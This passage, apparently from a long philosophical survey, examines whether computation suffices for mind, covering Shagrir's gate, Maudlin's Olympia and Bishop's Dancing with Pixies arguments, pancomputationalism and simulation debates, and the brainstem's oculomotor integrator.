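Kanai sums up the reply in a slogan: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Bishop and Nasuto quote it and disagree. They accept that voltages affect one another whatever anyone thinks, and that a good computational model has to correspond to the parts of a real mechanism. But they say this requirement limits which descriptions we should use and doesn't make the mechanism itself computational.

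Bishop and Nasuto consider the suggestion that evolution could replace the observer. A circuit in an animal's brain might have the function of computing something because computing it helped the animal's ancestors to survive. They answer that natural selection favours physical mechanisms that do useful things, and that the same mechanism still fits several computational descriptions. They are right about labels, because selection can't favour animals in which 5 volts means true over otherwise identical animals in which 0 volts does. But it could favour a relay that closes at 6.5 volts over one that closes at 3.5, if closing too easily made the animal flee from harmless shadows. Evolution can therefore help to settle how voltages are grouped, which is the part that matters.

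Another of their examples is a chess program that an artist uses to control a strip of coloured lights, with the colour of each lamp depending on a chess piece. They say that only the human practices around the program settle what it is doing. That is true of whether it is playing chess. But the program goes through the same transitions in both settings, so a computationalist can say that it performs the same computation for two purposes.

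Bishop and Nasuto reply directly to Kanai in two ways. First, they argue that "the right causal organization" names a type, which many systems could share, and that because types are abstract, a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to this one. If this objection were good, it would also apply to their own theory. Metabolism and self-production are types too, since bacteria and whales share them, and Bishop and Nasuto don't think whales need an observer to be alive. Second, they appeal to metabolism, but this appeal doesn't depend on whether computation is relative to an observer.

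### The reply tested on Shagrir's gate

By Ma and Kanai's first criterion, the gate with two voltages isn't intrinsically an AND gate or an OR gate, because renaming its states turns one into the other. Its intrinsic property is the structure that both names describe. The gate with three ranges is a better test, because we have to group its voltages into states before we can name them.

The gate's effective information for each grouping is the number of bits the inputs provide about the output when every combination of inputs is equally likely. With three ranges, one of the nine combinations gives H, one gives L and seven give M, so the effective information is 0.99 bits. With either grouping into two ranges, one of the four combinations gives a different output from the other three, so it is 0.81 bits. The three-range grouping, which is Coelho Mollo's answer, therefore scores highest, and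 AND and OR tie below it.

The result changes if we include the relay that closes at 6.5 volts and ask how much the inputs tell us about whether it closes:

| How we group the input voltages | Gate alone | Gate with a 6.5-volt relay |
|---|---|---|
| H, M and L separately | 0.99 bits | 0.50 bits |
| H as 1, M and L as 0 (AND) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| H and M as 1, L as 0 (OR) | 0.81 bits | 0.13 bits |

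AND now ranks first. Separating M from L no longer helps, because the relay responds to both the same way. Grouping M with H makes the result worse, because the relay then closes only one time in four when both inputs count as 1. With a relay that closes at 3.5 volts, the figures for AND and OR are swapped.

So Ma and Kanai are right that physical facts can favour one function over another. When a relay closes doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But which function the facts favour depends on whether we count the relay as part of the system, and that is a choice of partition. This doesn't undermine computational explanation, because a researcher who wants to know why the relay closes has a good reason to include it. Computational sufficiency, however, requires a boundary that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know. We might include everything that the gate's output affects. But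 5 volts warms a wire slightly more than 2 volts does, so M and L always differ in some effect, and a defender of sufficiency still has to say which effects count.

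## Maudlin's Olympia: can unused machinery matter to experience?

Most computationalists say that a system runs a program only if it would also have made the right transitions in situations that never arose. They require this so that rocks don't count as running the program for a mind. The counterfactual condition is natural for a calculator, which can add only if it would have given correct answers to sums that nobody entered, but it is less natural for a toothache. If a tooth hurts from 12:05 to 12:10, the pain seems to depend on what happens in the brain during those five minutes, not on what the brain would have done if somebody had rung the doorbell.

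In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Tim Maudlin turns this contrast into an argument against computational sufficiency. He asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that supposedly produces an experience. He gives no weight to the feeling that water pipes can't have toothaches, since he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons can. He also doesn't argue that rocks run every program. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018) that Maudlin presupposes that the counterfactual condition prevents this.

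### A machine that does almost nothing

Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape produces a toothache. Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that runs the program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, in which full stands for 1 and empty for 0. A real run might take millions of steps, but four are enough to show the method:

| Step | Trough | Water when Klara reaches it | What Klara does |
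|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Full | Empties it |
| 2 | B | Empty | Leaves it alone |
| 3 | C | Empty | Fills it |
| 4 | A again | Empty | Fills it |

We can then build a second machine, Olympia, that makes the same changes to the tape:

1. Arrange the troughs in the order in which Klara uses them. Klara returns to A at step 4, so put another trough in fourth place and join it to A with a pipe. The two troughs fill and empty together and count as one place on the tape.
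2. Run a mechanical arm along the row. It knocks out A's plug, passes over B, and pours water into C and then into A's second trough. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.
3. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases each latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
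4. Build five copies of Klara and jam their gears with blocks of wood. Four of them stand in the states that Klara goes through at the four steps, and the fifth stands in the state that comes next.
5. Run a chain from each float to the block in the matching copy. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, that copy starts running, and the arm stops. The fifth copy starts when the arm reaches the end of the row.

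The arm alone ignores its tape, so it does not really run a program. With the copies attached, Olympia meets the counterfactual condition. If C had been full, its float would have risen, and the third copy would have taken over in the same state that Klara would have been in. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a state of the program if a running copy is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough that Klara would have reached in that state. By this standard, Olympia goes through the right states whatever is on the tape. But on the original tape, no float moves, the chains hang slack, and all five copies stand still until the arm has finished.

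### Three claims that cannot all be true

Maudlin argues that the following claims are inconsistent:

1. **Sufficiency.** For any kind of experience, there is a program, a tape and a series of steps such that any machine going through those steps has the experience while it does so.
2. **Necessity.** A system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. **Supervenience.** If two systems engage in exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during that period.

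The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache while the arm moves along the original tape. If we disconnect the copies and run the arm again, the second claim implies no toothache, because the arm alone computes nothing of interest. But the physical activity is the same in both runs, so by the third claim they can't differ in experience.

A defender of sufficiency can't give up the first claim. Giving up the second would mean that an arm that ignores its tape could be in pain, so the program would have little to do with the pain. The defender therefore has to reject either the third claim or the assumption that the two runs involve the same activity.

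Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a difference in counterfactuals need not make a difference in activity. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, a ball launched differently might take a new path. But this ball takes the same path as before, and a physicist would explain its motion in the same way.

Maudlin also describes two smaller changes, in case removing five large machines seems too drastic. In one, we hang a thin piece of metal between the stationary gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam against the metal. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to move a block without breaking. Nothing else happens in Olympia at the moment they become too weak, yet on the computationalist's view the toothache stops.

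The same thing could happen in a brain. Suppose two recordings show every neuron in a person's brain firing in exactly the same pattern, but between them someone cut a connection that played no part in either pattern. Anyone who studied the recordings would infer that the person had the same experience twice. Maudlin says a computationalist must allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time. That conclusion seems too quick, because a brain missing one connection still has nearly all its organization, and many slightly different programs might be enough for the same experience. Maudlin needs Olympia because it lets him remove nearly all the unused abilities at once.

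### Does Olympia really run the program?

The philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. One could develop this objection by saying that Klara and Olympia conform to the same table, but only Klara carries out the steps that matter.

Some of the stricter accounts of implementation support that answer. Maudlin does exclude the easiest tricks, such as letting a rock change state just by sitting on a table. But one state of Olympia can be either a position of the arm or an arrangement of clockwork, and these have nothing physical in common. Godfrey-Smith's requirement that grouped states be similar would therefore exclude Olympia. Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account would also exclude it whenever the program returns to an earlier state, because the arm's position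 reveals which step the run has reached and the program's state does not.

These are good reasons to doubt that Olympia has a toothache if Klara does. But ordinary machines also have parts that do nothing during a particular run, and we can interfere with those parts too.

### Deleting the steps a robot never takes

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop starts with a robot whose program has the same fine-grained organization as a conscious being. The robot looks at an unchanging red square and keeps reporting its colour. Bishop deletes the transitions that the robot doesn't use, one series at a time, until the program can go through only one series of states. If the first robot sees bright red and the last sees nothing, the red must fade or vanish at some point, although each deletion removes only steps that the robot never takes. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that both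 robots have the same experience.

Bishop models the argument on Chalmers's fading qualia argument, but replacing neurons with chips preserves the brain's organization, whereas each of Bishop's deletions removes some of it. Chalmers holds that the deleted conditionals are part of what makes something a computation, so he can say that the experience shrinks along with the organization. He also argued that a rational subject couldn't be badly wrong about its own experience, but this does little to help Bishop, because a robot that can respond to less and less is hardly a rational subject.

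Bishop replies that insensitivity to the world can't remove the experience. Suppose the robot's camera fails and the memory that holds its images stays fixed on a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program runs as before, so its experience should be the same. This is true, but it isn't an objection to Chalmers's position, because the program would still respond if the contents of the memory changed, just as a person without working senses would respond to stimulation of the visual cortex.

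Ron Chrisley objected that the deletions change what the robot physically does, because a program needs a test only when it has two possible continuations to choose between. Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, answers with a simulated robot in a simulated room. Because the square is always red, a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can work out the result of each test beforehand. One compiler removes the tests along with the unused instructions. Another keeps every test and removes only the instructions the robot would have followed if the test had turned out differently, so its robot executes exactly the same instructions as the original.

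This answers Chrisley and shows that Maudlin's problem doesn't depend on a bizarre machine. But Chalmers can accept that the two robots do the same things and still say they differ in organization. Bishop needs the supervenience claim to rule that out.

### Dancing with pixies

Bishop uses the deletions to defend a larger argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". He illustrates it with a wheel that Turing described. The wheel has three positions and moves to the next one at each tick of a clock, unless a brake holds it still. If it starts in position 1 and the brake is on for two ticks and off for three, it goes through 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. Once we know this series, we can match it to the states of any open system, as Putnam did with his rock. The computer inside a robot has many more states than the wheel, but we can treat it in the same way:

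1. Suppose that a robot has experiences purely because of the program it runs.
2. When the input is fixed, the program goes through a single series of states.
3. Every open physical system goes through states that we can map to that series.
4. Transitions that the robot never uses make no difference to its experience.
5. So every open physical system has the robot's experiences.

Conscious pixies would then be dancing in every rock and cup of tea. Bishop thinks this is absurd enough to refute the first step.

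Douglas Hofstadter objects that we can make the mapping only after the run. Bishop replies that we could repeat exactly the same experiment on the robot. The second time, we would know every state in advance, and nobody thinks that our knowledge would take away the robot's experience. He also considers programs that use random numbers. If the random numbers make a difference, he says, the experience must depend on their physical source and not on the program. He doesn't apply the argument to brains, because he thinks it begs the question to assume that a brain moves between separate states as a digital computer does.

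The argument has a gap between its last two steps. Bishop defends step 4 with two robots that execute the same instructions. A rock executes no instructions, so a principle about systems with the same activity doesn't apply to it. Someone could accept that unused transitions don't matter and still hold that experience requires parts that actively affect one another in a certain pattern. On this view, both of Bishop's robots could see red even if the rock had no experience.

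Maudlin allows for such a view. He says that a brain made of silicon, or even of tanks and water pipes, might be conscious if its pattern of active causes matched that of a living brain. He denies only that running a program guarantees the right pattern, since Klara and Olympia run the same program. The view is a form of functionalism, but it is incompatible with computational sufficiency unless "running a program" includes a requirement about which parts are causally active.

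### Putting the abilities into the active parts

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), the philosopher Colin Klein tries to supply that requirement. He sums up the difficulty as "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." On his dispositional theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the computation, so extra structure like the copies of Klara is not needed.

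A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if we dropped it, so a disposition differs from a counterfactual. Similarly, a piece of metal that would jam a machine in other circumstances needn't take away the dispositions of the parts that are moving now. Attaching a separate machine that can replace the arm also doesn't make the arm itself sensitive to water. If computing consists in active parts exercising their own dispositions, Olympia's arm doesn't run Klara's program, whether or not the copies are attached.

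Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt fails. He says computationalists about experience are caught "between a rock and a hard place". Without the counterfactual condition they have to attribute minds to rocks, and with it their view conflicts with the idea that experience depends on activity.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma make a proposal close to Klein's. They require that any part that would have responded to different circumstances also help produce the system's present state. In their example, a circuit has two registers, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. The register y therefore helps determine the circuit's next state, and the same register would lead the circuit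 to a different state if its value were changed. A device that only plays back a recording of the circuit's outputs has no such register.

Olympia's arm carries out the computation while the copies of Klara are idle. The paper mistakenly says that Olympia fails because its arm is idle. The requirement still excludes Olympia, because the copies, which would respond to a different tape, contribute nothing to the present run.

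However, an active part can still have abilities it isn't using. Suppose we build the rule for y from two gates. The first gives 1 when x is 1 and u is 0, the second gives 1 when x is 0 and u is 1, and y becomes 1 if either gate gives 1. If u stays at 0, the second gate gives 0 at every step. We can jam its output at 0 without changing any value during the run, although the circuit would now give the wrong y if x were 0 and u were 1. Kanai and Ma could say that the second gate helps to produce the present state because the circuit uses its 0, but the jammed gate supplies the same 0.

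So Olympia's problem returns on a smaller scale. It also affects Klein's theory if a part's dispositions depend on inactive structure inside it. A defender of sufficiency could say that the jammed circuit still computes enough for the same experience. That is plausible for one gate, but if we keep jamming unused gates, we end up with something like Bishop's last robot.

### Accepting that experience depends on dispositions

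The remaining option is to reject the supervenience claim and accept that two brains could do exactly the same things for five minutes and differ in experience. There is some reason to take this option seriously. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how a system's parts constrain one another, counts inactive parts as well as active ones. They add that a unit in a neural network carries information even when it doesn't fire. A silent neuron carries information only because it would have fired in other circumstances, so anyone who thinks this information matters to experience already has a reason to think dispositions matter too.

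On the other side, they report Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred. Nobody expects a drug to work by acting only on neurons that were going to stay silent anyway. This suggests, but only weakly, that activity is what counts, because ordinary anaesthetics change the brain's activity and so can't show what would happen if only its dispositions changed. A drug that affected only silent neurons wouldn't settle the question either, because the active neurons would behave as before and the person would give the same reports whether or not the experience had gone.

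Anyone who accepts that experience depends on dispositions will find it harder to rely on the argument about replacing neurons with chips. Maudlin observes that people find the silicon brain convincing because they think only the pattern of activity matters, whatever carries it. If a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, it is harder to be confident that replacing every neuron would leave the toothache alone. Chalmers can consistently reply that the chips preserve the brain's dispositions and the metal does not. But Campero and colleagues report that Fekete and Edelman also want anyone who says that experience depends on what a system could do to explain how. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that Maudlin's argument needed an in-depth treatment of its own.

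### Why reasoning and memory are different

The role of unused machinery is much less puzzling for capacities than for experience. A woman thinking about lunch still remembers her childhood address. If an injury destroyed the connections that store it, she would lose the memory at once, even if those connections were idle when it happened. Remembering the address is partly being able to give it when asked. The counterfactual condition therefore causes no similar trouble for computational accounts of memory or reasoning.

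Maudlin agrees that intelligence and understanding depend on dispositions more than a toothache does, but he doubts that this is enough to protect computational accounts of them, because people exercise intelligence in particular acts. We could build an Olympia whose arm writes out the solution to a problem. It would write the same solution in the same way with or without the extra pieces of metal, but it would do so intelligently without them and stupidly with them.

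That is odd only if "intelligently" describes the movements of the arm. If it means that the solution came from an ability to solve problems of that kind, the arm didn't act intelligently in either run, because it would have written the same thing whatever the problem was. The copies of Klara have the ability, but they didn't produce the solution. Maudlin is right that an explanation of a particular answer has to mention the parts that produced it, and we can't identify those parts from the program alone.

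This is a reasonable demand on computational explanation, and researchers can usually meet it. An ordinary calculator adds 17 and 25 with largely the same circuits it would have used to add 18 and 25, so one account of how they work covers both sums. But if a calculator contained an arm that always wrote 42, plus a working calculator to be used if someone entered numbers other than 17 and 25, the arm and the backup calculator would each need a separate explanation.

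## The universe as a cellular automaton: minds if physics is computation

Every computer in the dispute is made of something, whether Klara's gears, Olympia's mechanical arm, silicon or neurons. Philosophers ask what that material must do to count as running a program. Ontic pancomputationalism holds that the material is itself a computation. If so, brains are computational at every level, and computationalism about the mind may seem to follow immediately.

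The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that supporters usually combine. The empirical claim is that some computational formalism describes every fundamental physical quantity, and every change in it, exactly, whereas a weather model only approximates the weather. The metaphysical claim is that the physical world consists of computation, with nothing more basic doing the computing. The first claim could be true without the second, since a grid of solid physical cells might follow an exact digital rule.

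### Cells or qubits

The oldest version treats space as a cellular automaton whose cells respond only to their neighbours. Konrad Zuse, who had built some of the first programmable computers, proposed it in 1967. *Computational universes* explains that, on this view, physical objects are computational entities within the grid, much as a ball in a video game is a pattern of pixels. Edward Fredkin developed the idea and, according to *The Computable Universe* (2018), thought such an automaton could model physics exactly. Stephen Wolfram has promoted it too. Part of the appeal is that the whole universe might unfold from a short program, a belief that *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) attributes to Zuse, Fredkin and Wolfram.

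On this view, nothing in nature really varies continuously. Space, time and every other quantity would have to come in steps, or emerge from things that do, on a scale too small for anyone to have noticed. In principle we could find traces of the steps. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions structural limits from a finite grid and rounding errors in the laws of physics. But there is no direct evidence for the classical version, and exact computational models of nature may not be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the classical version's supporters are motivated mainly by a wish for such models.

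Quantum mechanics is a more serious problem. Seth Lloyd (2013), in *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, asks three questions:

1. Can the universe, or part of it, carry out any computation that a Turing machine can? Yes, apart from limits on memory, because we have built computers.
2. Can a Turing machine simulate the universe efficiently? Probably not.
3. Is the universe a classical cellular automaton? No.

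A rough count shows why Lloyd doubts the second. Qubits can be entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe them together. A full classical description of n qubits can require 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 qubits is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* reports Lloyd's estimate that the entire universe can store 10⁹⁰ bits. A grid of classical cells would need far more cells than there seems to be room for. It would also have to reproduce the behaviour of entangled particles that are far apart, using only rules about neighbouring cells. A defender could let cells be neighbours in the grid but distant in the space we observe, though the theory would then lose much of its simplicity.

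Lloyd concludes that the universe is a quantum computer, which processes qubits. This version is as well supported as quantum mechanics itself, while the version that makes the most claims about hidden physics has the least evidence. But Lloyd's version may not add much to quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia says we can see it as quantum mechanics restated in the vocabulary of information, with the same empirical content. Lloyd disagrees, and thinks the quantum model explains why the universe contains both randomness and order.

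### What a perfect simulation would preserve

The general principle behind these proposals comes from David Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). Now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, it holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. If classical physics is true, a Turing machine cannot do this, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and a Turing machine has only countably many finite inputs. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system.

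He regarded the principle as empirical, though no single experiment could refute it. The conservation of energy has a similar status. We would give up either principle if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation matters for the philosophy of mind because it covers only inputs and outputs, and leaves open what happens in between. A computer perfectly simulates a system if, whenever we prepare the two in corresponding ways, our measurements of them are statistically indistinguishable. Deutsch calls such a computer a "black box". For example, a box that always outputs 0 perfectly simulates a prime-tester that always outputs 0. Even if a quantum computer could perfectly simulate a brain, it would follow that the computer had a mind only if matching inputs and outputs were enough for one, as behaviourism holds.

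In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks a weaker question than whether the principle is true: could a computer, given the initial state, simulate the final theory of physics to any accuracy we like, at least in its probabilities? Aaronson thinks that what physicists have learned about quantum gravity, including a limit on information that comes from the study of black holes, favours a yes. One technical obstacle is that putting a theory that distinguishes left from right, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, onto a grid produces an unwanted extra symmetry. Physicists have made progress on ways around this problem.

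Mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that physics is computable. *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine* (2025) cites an example by Pour-El and Richards, in which well-behaved equations with a computable starting point have a solution that no Turing machine can compute. Nobody knows whether anything in nature behaves this way. Randomness is a more familiar case. Suppose we check a radioactive sample every second and write 1 if any atom has decayed and 0 if none has. If decay is truly random, an endless record would almost certainly be uncomputable, because there are uncountably many such records and only countably many Turing machines. That would rule out a strictly deterministic automaton, but not the views of Aaronson and Deutsch, who require only that the computer get the probabilities right.

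### Recent arguments that nothing could compute the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue from mathematical logic that the universe can't be a simulation:

1. A computational theory of everything would be a consistent formal system, with finitely many axioms, that could express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every such system leaves some true statements unprovable.
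3. Some of these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So no algorithm could derive all the physical facts from the theory.
5. Every simulation runs an algorithm, so the universe isn't a simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a system can follow a rule without proving anything about it. Redden's example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. No method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but anyone can work out the next step by counting live cells. To rule out computation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature must solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next.

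This reply is convincing, and the third step has a further weakness. Gödel's theorem shows that some statements about numbers are unprovable, but not that any statement about a black hole's state is among them. Faizal and colleagues also cite undecidable questions from physics itself, such as whether a system of many particles will ever reach thermal equilibrium. Wolpert (2024) says in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that such results don't conflict with the thesis that a Turing machine could predict every measurement, because nobody could measure the properties in question. Aaronson's remarks also cast doubt on the last step, because even if our physics were uncomputable, a larger universe with uncomputable physics could still simulate ours.

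In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is only a conjecture. Applying it to a brain, they add, would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the equations that govern them, and they argue that we will never have either. This may well rule out copying someone's brain particle by particle. But they say they don't claim the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them, so their argument leaves open whether the brain's physics is a computation.

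Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or a low-resolution Earth that still matched observations of high-energy neutrinos. Even the least demanding of the three was impossible in a universe with physics like ours. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal. In their summary of it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one but deny that this addresses the hypothesis that we are simulated. Vazza does allow for simulators whose universe has very different physics. Zuse's proposal doesn't need an outside computer, and a universe that computes its own next state has exactly the resources it needs.

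So these arguments leave the empirical claim open, at least in its quantum form. Suppose, then, that it is true.

### A block and a Turing machine

The Game of Life makes the consequences for the mind easier to see, because its physics is a computation by stipulation. The cells form a square grid, and each is live or dead. At every step:

- A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
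- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

A cell and its neighbours can be in 2⁹, or 512, arrangements, so we could write the rule as a table with 512 lines. In 140 of those arrangements, the middle cell is live at the next step.

A Game of Life grid might have only four live cells, arranged in a square called a block. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so it survives. No dead cell has more than two, so none comes to life, and the block never changes. Berlekamp and colleagues showed that the Game of Life can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, so a second grid can hold a pattern that works as a Turing machine and tests numbers for primality.

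Both grids follow the same 512-line rule, so if "computation" means following that rule, the motionless block computes just as much as the prime-tester does. Someone who knew only the rule couldn't tell which grid contained a machine that does arithmetic. If a vast pattern in a third grid could think, its thinking would be computation in the same sense as the block's sitting still. Minds would then be computational only because everything is, so calling them computational wouldn't distinguish them from anything else.

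A supporter could answer that a computation includes its starting state as well as its rule. Together these do determine everything the second grid will ever do. But we still need a theory of which patterns count as Turing machines, and another of which count as minds. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), whether we can identify such things from low-level behaviour is an open research question. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) finds that even for self-replication, which is much simpler than thought, it matters *how* a system carries out its computations.

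The triviality arguments apply here too. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. On an infinite, otherwise empty grid, the total state never repeats, so Putnam's construction works on a lone glider as it did on the rock, even though the rule the glider follows is entirely objective. Chalmers's reply also works, since an extra live cell beside the glider can break it up. But that reply comes from a theory of implementation, which we don't get just from knowing that physics is a computation.

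### The wrong privileged level

Ontic pancomputationalism singles out one of a system's many computations, the one at the lowest level, in the cells of an automaton or in qubits. This is a poor choice for psychology because the state of a brain at that level changes completely from one moment to the next, even while the person goes on seeing a cup at the same distance. A psychologist who thinks the visual system calculates depth by comparing two images has to defend this as a description of neurons, because the rule for the automaton's cells would be the same if the visual system worked differently.

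The view gives computational sufficiency only limited support. In *Pancomputationalism* (2025), Vincent Müller notes that, on the realist version, reproducing an agent's computational structure would necessarily reproduce its emergent properties. This is plainly true at the lowest level of the Game of Life, where copying every cell of the prime-tester to an empty part of the grid produces a second prime-tester. But a copy of every cell is just another object of the same kind. Seth or Bishop and Nasuto could agree that an exact physical duplicate of a living person would be conscious, and add that metabolism is one of the patterns a duplicate has to include.

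Computationalists make a stronger claim, that a silicon brain would have a mind because it runs the same program as a living one, even though the underlying cells or qubits would be in a very different pattern. Ontic pancomputationalism does not imply this. Computationalists would still need the fading and dancing qualia arguments to support it.

### Is a simulated block a block?

The view might help in one place. Searle's remark about simulated storms and Bishop and Nasuto's criterion for instantiating a process both contrast a real thing with a mere computation. If hardware is itself computation, the contrast can't take that form.

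Since the Game of Life can carry out any computation, we can build a pattern that works as a computer and program it to simulate a small Game of Life containing a block. The real block and the simulated one are both computations, but at different levels. The real block consists of four live cells of the grid, while each cell of the simulated block corresponds to a part of the computer's memory made of many cells. A glider on the main grid can crash into the real block, but if we aim it at the simulated one, it will only damage the computer. A simulated glider can crash into the simulated block.

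If physics is computation, then "it's only a computation" is no objection to a simulated mind, because the original mind is a computation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a program that approximately describes a system from a machine that computes the same function as another machine. If storms and brains are computers, an exact simulation of either computes the same function as the original. This helps the computationalist, who no longer has to explain how a computation could become something of an entirely different kind.

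But it doesn't settle the argument, which repeats the dispute about rain and addition. An opponent can say that having experiences is like stopping gliders on the main grid, which requires a pattern in the lowest-level cells. The computationalist can reply that having experiences is like testing for primes, which works equally well at any level.

Wolpert used a theorem about self-referring programs to prove that if a universe has computable laws and can contain a computer whose memory can always be extended, it can simulate itself, including the computer and the person running it. Wolpert adds that the person and the simulated person would both be "you", and equally real. The proof establishes that the two would go through the same steps, but the claim that they would be the same person depends on Wolpert's explicit decision not to distinguish between real and simulated universes.

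At the other extreme, Gordon McCabe argues in *Universe creation on a computer* that a digital simulation has no objective relation to what it simulates. It exists only as a physical process in the computer's components, so nobody could live in it. His premise is too strong, because in the Game of Life computer it is an objective fact that changing certain memory cells would change what happens to the simulated block. McCabe would have a stronger case if he argued that an objective relation of this kind isn't enough for a mind.

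### What runs the cells?

Most people assume that there can't be software without hardware. If the universe is a cellular automaton, we can ask what its cells are and what makes them follow the rule. Ontic pancomputationalists have given several answers. Fredkin suggested that our universe runs on a computer in another one, whose physics we have no access to. As *The Computable Universe* points out, that physics could be very different from ours, because so many kinds of machine can run the same automaton. But this answer gives up the metaphysical claim, since the computation still has a medium, even if we can't reach it.

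The physicist John Wheeler said that the basic elements of the universe are abstract yes-or-no events, located nowhere in space or time. The objection is that abstract things, such as numbers, don't do anything. Nobody has explained how pure computations could have causes and effects, or how they could make up the redness of a tomato. Structuralists, who hold that there is nothing to the world except its computational structure, have a better reply about causes. Physics describes an electron's charge only by what it does, so perhaps there is nothing more to charge than that. But structuralists then face Newman's objection to Russell, and to avoid it they have to say that the relations between cells are real causal ones. That is sensible, but it adds causation, which a purely abstract computation lacks.

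If the cells have some nature of their own beyond the rule they follow, experience might depend on that nature. Computation could then be insufficient for a mind even if physics is exactly computational, roughly as Anderson and Piccinini suspect. If the metaphysical claim is true, experience has nothing but computation to depend on, and since we have experiences, some computation must be enough to produce them. This is the strongest support ontic pancomputationalism can offer a defender of sufficiency, but it won't persuade critics, because anyone who doubts that computation alone could amount to a headache will take the existence of headaches as a reason to reject the metaphysical claim.

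### Dodig-Crnkovic's computing nature

Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic defends a version that doesn't depend on grids. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) defines info-computationalism as the view that the physical universe is best understood as computational processes operating on informational structures. In her view, information takes the place of matter and energy. Müller, her opponent in the dialogue, observes that info-computationalism combines a thesis about processes with a thesis about structure, so it fails if any process is not a computation.

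In *Computational Natural Philosophy*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2023) says that the view doesn't require a discrete world, because analog and quantum processes can compute too. Her central notion is morphological computation, a process that changes or generates forms. One of her examples is Turing's 1952 chemical model of how biological patterns develop. She thinks the chemicals are computing, though Turing didn't suggest this. On her account, cognition is morphological computation in layers, from the chemistry of single cells up to networks of neurons. She agrees with critics that a Turing machine processing symbols is an inadequate model of human thought.

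This makes her view more flexible than Putnam's or Fodor's, and it directs attention to what cells and tissues contribute. It also makes "cognition is computation" very hard to deny. If changing form, as an ice cube does when it melts, is enough for computing, the claim excludes almost nothing, and any explanation has to come from the details of the layers, which biologists can study without calling them computations.

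Info-computationalism also gives little support to the view that the right program is enough for a mind. If thinking involves computation in the chemistry of cells as well as in the signals between them, a silicon brain that matched only the signals would leave out some of the computation. On this point Dodig-Crnkovic is closer to the biological naturalists than to Chalmers. She also says that the achievements of language models such as GPT-4 support the computational philosophy of nature. Their success shows that artificial networks can handle language, but it can't be evidence that nature computes, because if every physical process computes, the networks would have been computing even if they had never produced a sensible sentence.

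## The circuit that holds the eyes still: what computation explains

If melting ice computes, what do neuroscientists add when they say that part of the brain computes something? The oculomotor integrator, a small circuit in the brainstem, is a good test case. Neuroscientists have recorded from it, damaged it and mapped its connections. We can write the computation they attribute to it in one line, and a stone lying in the sun performs much the same computation.

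### Why the eyes need a memory

When someone glances to the right, neurons in the brainstem send a brief burst of signals that turns the eyes. The eye muscles are elastic, so after the burst they pull the eyes back towards the centre unless a steady signal holds the eyes in place. *Horizontal gaze-evoked nystagmus in pontine gaze palsy* (2025) calls the burst a pulse and the steady signal a step. The pulse encodes how fast the eyes should move, and the step encodes where they should stay.

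The integrator turns the pulse into the step. Integrating, as in calculus, means adding up a quantity over time, and adding up velocity gives a change of position. Eyes that turn at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second have turned 5 degrees. *A geometric method for eigenvalue problems with low-rank perturbations* explains that the circuit also receives velocity signals from the balance system of the inner ear, so that an animal can keep its gaze steady while its body moves. The circuit integrates these signals in the same way.

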